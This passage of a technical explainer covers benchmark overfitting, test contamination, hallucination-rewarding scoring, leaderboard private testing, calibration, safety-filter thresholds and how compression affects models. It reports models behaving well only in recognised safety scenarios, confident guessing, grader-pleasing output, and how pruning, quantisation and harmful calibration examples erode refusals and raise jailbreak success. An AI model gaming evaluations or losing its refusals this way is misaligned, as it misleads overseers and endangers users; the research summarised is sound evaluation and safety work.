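where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a given error is below $z$. This comes to 0.56 points for 2 versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The company would see an improvement of almost 2 points that doesn't exist. A second test with new questions would expose the mistake, because the winner would on average do no better on it than the others.

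If the versions differ in true quality, some of the winner's lead is real. For example, if true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner scores about 2.6 points above the average version and is truly better by half of that, so choosing by score is still worthwhile.

Instead of random error, a test may have a bias toward a trait it shouldn't reward, such as long answers. If length affects the scores as much as quality does, the winner is on average 1.3 points better in quality and gets another 1.3 points from length. A second test with the same bias will show the whole lead again. If the company builds its next 20 versions from the winner, the answers will probably get longer again, although nobody has trained the model to write at length.

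*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, notes that developers use test scores throughout development to select data, network designs and training algorithms, as well as finished models.

### Tests that reach the training data

Choosing training data by test scores, as the K2 team did, is reasonable, but the same tests then overstate the finished model's ability. A developer can avoid this by reserving other tests for the finished model. For its 2024 Tülu 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI divided its tests into a development group and an unseen group, and did not look at scores on the unseen group while choosing data and methods.

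Test questions can also leak into web text and from there into a training corpus, which is called *contamination*. If a model can answer 60 percent of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of them, it will score 64 percent and beat an uncontaminated model that can answer 62 percent. To look for this effect, researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of a popular school arithmetic test. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), reports that some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

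Developers delete training passages that match test questions, but paraphrases and translations are hard to catch, so new questions are safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes two new cybersecurity tests, which the company added because the model's exposure to past software flaws could have affected its results on older tests.

Test makers can also keep their questions private, though outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave private test sets more weight in its overall index in September 2026, and by late October they made up most of it. The company compared public and private questions from its test of factual knowledge across 86 models. The models ranked almost identically on both sets, with a correlation of 0.991, and scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions on average, so leaks don't seem to have raised the scores.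 However, the company had just removed questions that had become too easy, which may have included any that most models had memorised.

Contamination is harder to handle in safety tests, because a model might recognise a published scenario and behave well only there. The agentic misalignment scenarios have been public since 2025, so later training corpora may include them, along with articles explaining what the model should have done. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the problem by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the scenarios. This won't work for newer models, which need unpublished scenarios. A developer could also compare how a model behaves in a famous scenario and in a new one of the same kind. A large gap would suggest recognition, or training too close to the test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

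### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, traces the problem to pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the paper's analysis implies that a base model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests penalise that answer.

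Some tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$ if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know", so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine use this scoring rule.

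The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score from answering is then

$$S(p) = p - L(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, the test needs a penalty of

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

This gives a penalty of 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent.

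OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher if only accuracy counts. It answered 51 more questions out of every 100 than the other model, for a net increase of 2 right answers and 49 wrong ones. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below zero, and so below a program that always printed "I don't know".

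The *Nature* paper tests whether the scoring method affects the case for adopting a remedy. The researchers had four models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and told them to decline if the two answers disagreed. They scored the results by plain accuracy, then again after telling each model that declining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The table gives the average score per question, with scores from the second method converted to the penalty scale.

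| Model | Accuracy, ordinary answers | Accuracy, with the check | Stated penalty, ordinary answers | Stated penalty, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they used the stated penalty. The wording of the test also affected the results. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to answer every question raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they answered too often even when told the penalty.

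These results show that accuracy scores discourage a remedy, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers' choice of tests. Training experiments give more direct evidence that scoring can change behaviour. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

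### How often current models guess

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting.

| Model | Measured in 2026 | "Hallucination rate" |
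|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partly right answers and refusals. A rate of 59 percent is therefore a share of those responses, not of all the model's answers. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 percent of the questions right, so its rate of 11 percent means it was wrong on about 5 percent of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, but it also got more questions right than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

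Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a pharmacist might prefer Carbon even if someone settling a pub argument might prefer Fable 5.2. Fable got 79 percent of the questions right and about 12 percent wrong. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which puts Fable ahead of Carbon by 67 to 54. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the two would be roughly level, and if it deducted 9, Carbon would be far ahead and Fable would score below zero.

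Scoring rules also affect tests of values. VAL-Bench counts a model as consistent if it refuses to argue for either side of a controversy. Gupta and colleagues ranked Claude Haiku 3.5 first on this test with 68.8 points, but it had refused both sides of 15 percent of the controversies. If these refusals earned half marks, its score would fall to about 61 and it would drop to third, behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

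### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would have been about 2 standard errors too high on average.

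The contests also supply data that developers can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together had received 29.7 percent. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of that gain may carry over to ordinary conversations, since Arena prompts come from ordinary users, but developers with more of the data would still have an advantage in the ranking.

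Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared in few contests. The Arena's organisers disputed the findings, saying they had not been unfair to developers who submitted fewer models, because any developer could submit more. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models, since the public couldn't try them.

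The first reply is weak if, as Singh and colleagues report, only some developers knew that they could test many versions. The second is stronger, though it doesn't address the statistical problem. New votes after a release would gradually correct a lucky score, but the developer would still have released the version that best suited the Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time.

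### Reference pictures and automatic judges

Image developers have long relied on the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its contents. FID then compares a generator's pictures with a reference set of real ones:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

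Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the reference and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how those features vary together. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better, and 0 means the averages and the variation both match.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is strength of colour, and a set of holiday snapshots has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while a set of film posters has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that matches the snapshots scores 0 against them and 10 against the posters. One that matches the posters gets the opposite scores. A good score therefore means that the images resemble the reference set in the features extracted by a classifier, which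 has its own training data. The formula doesn't measure beauty or how well an image follows a prompt.

Ho and colleagues reported that their 2020 diffusion model had an FID of 3.17 when they compared its output with the training images and 5.24 when they used held-out images. In 2023, Kirstain and colleagues ranked versions of Stable Diffusion and found that FID against a standard set of photographs put them in nearly the opposite order from human raters. Raters liked the vivid pictures that strong guidance produces, which look less like ordinary photographs.

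FID also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. GenEval, from 2023, checks this using an object detector to look for the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. But the detector stays the same while the generators improve. Suppose it wrongly fails 10 percent of correct pictures and wrongly passes 10 percent of incorrect ones. A generator that is right half the time will score 50 percent, because the errors cancel. One that is right 95 percent of the time will score only 86 percent, and most of its recorded failures will be the detector's mistakes. A developer who keeps trying to raise that score will be fitting the generator to the detector.

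*GenEval 2* (Kamath et al., 2025) reports that GenEval has drifted from human judgment. The two agreed well when GenEval came out, but its scores for recent models differed from people's by as much as 17.7 percentage points. The paper proposes harder prompts and a new scoring method, which will also need replacing as generators improve. The drift matters for training data too, because the Lens team used GenEval to compare caption styles. The three models in that comparison were small, though, so their scores may have been low enough for GenEval's detector to still be reliable.

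### Tests and everyday use

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer, but the *Nature* paper acknowledges that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A person who asks about a lift's weight limit needs more certainty than one who asks what an acronym stands for, and the model has to infer this from the question. A test that states the penalty measures whether a model can follow a known rule, which is easier than inferring one.

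Averages can also hide changes that users would notice. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.

The larger GPT-6.2 Astra came second on that index in November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that most feedback on it was negative. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. His collection of reactions isn't a representative survey, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said at the release that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

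Some test designers are trying to make their tests more like real work. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test, built with the software company Harvey, in which graders check each document against the case files. A document that contains a serious invented fact gets no credit, even if it meets every listed requirement.

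## Calibration data: confidence, thresholds and compression

*Calibration* can mean adjusting a finished model's confidence, setting a threshold or compressing the model, and each uses its own data. Examples for confidence and thresholds have to be held out (kept out of training), because a model's confidence on its training examples is a poor guide to its confidence on new ones. Compression usually uses ordinary web text.

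Calibration sets are all tiny compared with pretraining data, which runs to trillions of tokens. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to set a threshold, and a typical sample for compressing a model is about 260,000 tokens.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a model is calibrated if 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. A calibrated model isn't necessarily accurate. If half the correct answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes", a program that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help predict the answer to any particular question.

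The standard measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 40 at 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 15 points below its confidence in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

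Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share, as with the nurse sentence. Preference training has no such target, and makes the answers that raters favour more probable whether or not they are right more often. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after post-training.

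Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and chat versions of six open models from 2024 and 2025 on a broad multiple-choice test. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points, but they also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.22. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE was only 0.11, while Gemma 3 4B's was 0.42. Post-training caused most of the increase, and the chat format added a little. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence rating reduced the calibration error without retraining.

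In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on demonstrations kept its confidence calibrated, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO made it overconfident. Another round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that testing also contributes to overconfidence, since developers rarely measure calibration and most tests reward guessing.

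A cheaper repair is *temperature scaling*, one of several after-training methods that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer freezes the weights and chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set. If a model always gives one of two options a probability of 90 percent but is right only 75 percent of the time, the best value is $T = 2$, which lowers the 90 percent to 75.

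The adjustment keeps the options in the same order, so the model's top choice stays the same. But it affects anything that uses the confidence. A product that sends answers below 80 percent confidence to a human reviewer would have sent none of these before the adjustment, and would now send all of them.

A single number also can't correct errors that differ between subjects. If half of those questions were on history, where the model was right 90 percent of the time, and half on law, where it was right 60 percent, $T = 2$ would make it underconfident in history and leave it overconfident in law. The method suits questions with fixed options better than open-ended requests, since a paragraph of advice has no single probability of being right.

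### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses calibration data to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, rather than to correct the probabilities.

Take 99 questions with known answers and an error allowance of 10 percent. For each question, the developer computes a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. The cut-off is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ scores, where

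$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the allowance. Here $k$ = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system answers each new question with every option that has a probability of at least 0.15. That may be one option when the model is sure and three when it isn't.

The proof ranks the new question's score together with the 99 old ones. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The proof doesn't require the model to be good or its probabilities to be calibrated, but a bad model gives large, uninformative sets.

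The argument requires calibration data that resembles the inputs the system receives in use. Suppose a developer calibrates a medical chatbot on exam questions, but patients describe their symptoms in vague, misspelt messages. The scores for these messages will tend to be higher than the calibration scores, and the 90 percent figure no longer holds.

The guarantee is also an average, over users and over possible calibration sets. Suppose 80 percent of users write in English and get sets that contain the right answer 94 percent of the time, while the rest write in Swahili and get sets that contain it 74 percent of the time. The overall rate is the guaranteed 90 percent, but the Swahili speakers' sets miss the right answer more than four times as often. With only 99 calibration cases, the true overall rate also typically varies by about 3 points either way, depending on which cases are drawn.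 More cases reduce that variation but don't help the Swahili speakers, who need a separate cut-off calculated from Swahili cases.

### Where a safety filter cuts

Many products run a separate classifier that scores each message for how likely it is to be unsafe. The cut-off for that score determines what users can send and receive. Stability AI applied the same kind of cut-off to training data, setting it at 0.1 for pornographic images.

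A common way to choose it is to collect labelled examples and pick the score that catches, say, 95 percent of the unsafe ones. Suppose this also flags 5 percent of the safe ones, and that 1 percent of real messages are unsafe. Out of 10,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Safe (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged messages, about 16 percent, are unsafe. On a labelled set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages, about 95 percent of the same filter's flags would be correct, so a developer who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the filter's accuracy in real use. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 1 percent for even half of the flags to be correct in real use, and raising the cut-off that far would let more unsafe messages through.

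The two kinds of error affect different people. The 495 false alarms affect users with an ordinary reason to write something that looks dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist planning a fictional murder. The 5 misses may harm people who have never used the product. The company pays for reviewers and appeals, and it probably hears more from blocked users than from the victims of a message it missed. A single refusal rate doesn't show this trade-off. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusals of harmful and benign prompts separately, with and without a guard model.

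A developer who is willing to put numbers on these harms can calculate the cut-off. Let a false alarm cost $F$ and a miss cost $M$. Flagging a message with probability $p$ of being unsafe has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and letting it through costs $pM$, so flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything the classifier scores above 5 percent. This threshold is right only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. If a score of 5 percent corresponds to a true probability of 1 percent, the filter will block far more than the developer intended.

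A single example can matter more in setting a threshold than in adjusting confidence or compressing a model. If a filter must catch 95 percent of 200 unsafe examples, it may miss ten, so the cut-off sits just above the ten lowest-scoring examples and the other 190 hardly affect it. If those ten are harmless messages that somebody labelled wrongly, they account for all the permitted misses. The cut-off then has to be low enough to catch every truly unsafe example in the set, which increases false alarms.

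### How compression uses a sample of text

A model that fits on a laptop usually has compressed weights. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer digits. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of 16 values, and the file is about a quarter of its former size. *Pruning* sets some of the weights to zero, often half of them. (Scattered zeros save nothing unless the software or hardware can skip them.)

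Rounding every weight to the nearest allowed value requires no data. But some rounding errors do more harm than others, and most popular methods use a calibration text to find out which. The quantisation method GPTQ works through the network layer by layer. As Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, set out, it looks for compressed weights $\hat W$ that minimise

$$\lVert WX - \hat W X\rVert_2^2$$

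where $W$ is the layer's original weights and $X$ is the input that reaches the layer when the model reads the calibration text. Suppose a layer has two inputs and rounding shifts each weight by 0.1. If the first input is typically 10 and the other 0.1, the errors change the output by 1 and by 0.01, so the method should protect the weight on the large input.

Errors can also offset each other. If the two inputs are always equal in the calibration text, errors of +0.1 on one weight and −0.1 on the other cancel, and the formula gives a total error of zero. If the inputs differ when the model processes Japanese or computer code, the errors no longer cancel, but the formula does not include that error because it uses only the calibration text.

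The pruning method Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of its input, and deletes the weights with the lowest products:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Wanda would delete a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 before a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20, because the larger weight scores 0.5 and the smaller one scores 2. AWQ, a quantisation method, uses the inputs only to find the most important weights and rescale them so that rounding causes less error.

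In GPTQ's formula, the target is the original model's output. The calibration text supplies the inputs on which the compressed copy has to stay close to that output, whereas in fine-tuning the text would be an example to imitate.

A diffusion model's calibration set needs inputs from many denoising steps for each prompt, so 100 prompts and 20 steps give 2,000 inputs. The same weights handle nearly pure static at the start of generation and an almost finished picture at the end, and the values inside the network can have very different ranges at the two ends. For example, they might run from −2 to 2 in the early steps and from −8 to 8 in the late ones. If a developer quantises these values as well as the weights and calibrates only on early steps, the 16 available levels will cover only −2 to 2, and values outside that range will be cut off. Errors also build up, because each step starts from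 the previous step's output.

### When the choice of text matters

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bank, for example, should calibrate on financial text. They compressed models using about 260,000 tokens of calibration text from Wikipedia, the general web, or the training examples of ten financial tasks. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions that mostly involve financial calculations, on which the model scored 62.7 before compression.

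| Method | Points lost with Wikipedia text | Points regained with financial examples |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| SparseGPT (half the weights pruned) | 18.3 | 8.6 |
| Wanda (half the weights pruned) | 40.8 | 8.1 |

The choice of calibration text hardly mattered when compression did little damage. When the damage was large, the financial examples recovered part of the loss, while switching from Wikipedia to web text gave no consistent improvement. The financial examples mostly restored abilities the model had before compression. On two of the tasks, they fixed 53 percent of the errors that compression had introduced but only 16 percent of those the original model also made.

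Across two model families, damage and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.74 over 90 combinations of method and task. Some of that correlation is automatic, because both quantities subtract the same Wikipedia score, and a score that is low by chance raises both. Bad luck can't explain the main result for pruning, because Ye and colleagues redrew the Wikipedia sample three times and the financial examples did better in all 36 comparisons.

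He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found larger effects at 4 bits. When they calibrated GPTQ on questions about code instead of Wikipedia text, Qwen2.5-7B's programming score rose from 34 to 43. For Llama 3 8B, using Japanese web text instead of English cut the maths score from 31 to 17. The Qwen result may still fit the damage rule, since the same model scored 62 with AWQ, which suggests that GPTQ had damaged it badly. But the score with AWQ also rose, from 62 to 69, which is harder to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' finding that AWQ gains almost nothing.

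Choosing between two general-purpose texts makes less difference. In *LFQ* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.0 on a maths test when calibrated on Wikipedia text and 73.4 when calibrated on web text. Monaco and colleagues picked passages for their varied vocabulary, which raised average scores by less than a point compared with picking passages at random.

### Answers that change while the score holds

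Even a different random sample from the same corpus can change which compression method looks best. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, by using each to compress four models with the same five samples of web text and scoring the results on two tests. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method depended on the sample. Averages over all five samples were mostly stable, but someone who downloads a compressed model gets one made with a single sample.

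The scores were often close because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. In one test of 1,000 arithmetic problems, GPTQ alone solved about 91 problems on average and AWQ alone solved about 85, so GPTQ scored 0.6 points higher. Singh also examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in score. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

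Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised models for social bias and found that up to 21 percent of answers flipped between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall score. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change. Bias worsened by up to 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1 percent for others.

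Pruning can make a model more biased without making it much worse at predicting text. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) removed half of Mistral-7B's weights using Wanda, a pruning method, calibrated on 128 web passages. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5 percent, small enough to pass most quality checks. But on questions whose correct answer was "can't tell", the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28 to 52 percent. Two other models showed almost no change until the researchers removed 70 percent of the weights. Rath and Maliakkal used the same corpus throughout, so their results don't show whether calibrating on different text would have prevented the increase in stereotyped answers.

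*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) suggests that calibrating on examples of stereotypes isn't enough by itself to reduce bias. With sentences about stereotypes as the calibration text, ordinary GPTQ produced a compressed copy of a Mistral model that preferred the stereotyped sentence 62 percent of the time, where 50 would be neutral. Changing the objective to penalise bias as well brought this down to 57 percent with the same text. The result makes sense because the ordinary objective preserves the original model's reaction to a stereotype, whatever that reaction is.

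### What happens to refusals

If calibration preserves the original model's behaviour on the chosen text, including dangerous requests in that text should help preserve refusals. This matters because the chat models people run at home are often 4-bit copies made by a third party, and the developer tested only the original for safety.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 11 compressed copies of models with up to 7 billion parameters, made using AWQ or GPTQ. In seven of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Harsher compression reduces safety further. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) quantised the network's internal values as well as its weights. GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's average safety score from 62 to 36, while another method at the same precision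 cut it to 51.

Compressing a model to 4 bits doesn't always make it refuse less. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that a plain 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 35 percent of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), compared with 45 percent for the original. The copy also refused harmless requests written in the same style more often, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. By contrast, when Kaya supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued the answer more often than the original did.

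To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise. On average these versions hardly changed either model's behaviour, so the exact pattern of errors matters. AWQ, which uses calibration data to shape that pattern, reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's at the same file size. Yet the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same Llama model, tested on different prompts, fell by 23 points. A result for one compressed copy therefore may not hold for another.

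Neither of them varied the calibration text, but Chhabra and Khalili (2025) did in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used Wanda to prune half the weights of two Llama models, calibrating either on harmful requests with refusals or on ordinary instructions with safety-related content removed. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse when given 100 harmful requests, with and without a suffix designed to defeat refusals.

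| Model and test | Original | Pruned, refusal examples | Pruned, ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain request | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, with suffix | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain request | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with suffix | 1% | 4% | 13% |

The refusal examples helped, mainly against attacks. The effect was modest, at most about ten requests in a hundred, and is probably overstated because the calibration and test requests came from the same collection. Using some calibration text mattered more than which text was used. When the researchers pruned Llama 2 by removing its smallest weights, without using any data, the model failed to refuse 60 percent of plain requests.

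The effects are much larger when a compression method also fine-tunes the weights on the sample. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 2 to 4 bits with one such method and only ten examples. Attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on the original model, 18.5 percent after compression with harmless examples, and 77.4 percent after compression with harmful requests and answers. The examples act as training data here, and a little fine-tuning was already known to remove refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) tries to restore refusals during quantisation, using 150 harmful and 50 benign samples.

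Developers who remove whole layers from a model usually retrain it afterwards, and the choice of training examples also affects which behaviors return. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that pruning reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in every model family, from a range of 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. The original Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts but also 51 percent of benign ones. Retraining the pruned model with safety examples in the mixture restored both high refusal rates. When it was retrained without them, it refused 50 percent of unsafe prompts and only 6 percent of benign ones.

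## Working out which data caused a behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a dataset and then examined the resulting model. Developers often start instead with a finished model that behaves strangely, and want to know which training documents are responsible. People who supply data need similar knowledge to judge how their contributions affect a model.

*Data attribution* means estimating how a model's output would change if given training items were absent. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines the effect of a single item $i$ in a dataset $D$ as

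$$\Delta_i = V(\theta_{D\setminus i}) - V(\theta_D)$$

where $V$ is any measurable behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer. $\theta_D$ is the weights after training on everything, and $\theta_{D\setminus i}$ is the weights after training without item $i$.

A training document can resemble an output without having caused it. Suppose 500 web pages in the training data give the height of the Eiffel Tower in the same words, and a model repeats them. Deleting any one of those pages would make almost no difference to the model's answer. Documents can also cause outputs that look nothing like them. For example, training on insecure code led models to praise Nazis.

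### Retraining without the item

The direct way to measure a training item's effect is to delete it, train again and compare the two models. In the toy corpus about the nurse, deleting one of the 80 "she" sentences leaves 79 out of 99, so the predicted probability of "she" falls from 0.8 to about 0.798.

Nobody can test every item in a real corpus this way. The open model OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 3.2 billion training documents, so testing each one would take 3.2 billion training runs. Random variation between training runs would also hide most of the effects. In the experiment on unsafe images, results varied by several percentage points between copies of one model trained on identical data, and no single image is likely to matter that much.

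Retraining works better for large groups of items. Tice and colleagues needed only one extra run to find out what happens when the training data contains no discussion of AI. But they had to choose which group to remove before they started, and a developer trying to explain a strange output may not know which group to remove.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the result of retraining from the finished model alone. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s. If $f$ measures the behaviour, removing item $z$ from a dataset of $N$ items changes it by about

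$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how strongly training on the item pushes each weight, and $\nabla f$ describes how the behaviour changes with each weight. $H$, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. The formula uses its inverse because the rest of the data constrains some weights less than others, and those weights move further when an item is removed.

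The nurse example has one number to train, the raw score behind the probability. At a probability of 0.8, the gradient for a "she" sentence is −0.2, and both $\nabla f$ and $H$ are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The formula gives a change of −0.2/100 = −0.002, which is almost exactly right. But adding the estimates for removing 60 "she" sentences predicts a fall to 0.68, when the true answer is 0.5. The formula assumes that an item's effect stays the same as other items are removed, and that assumption fails for large groups.

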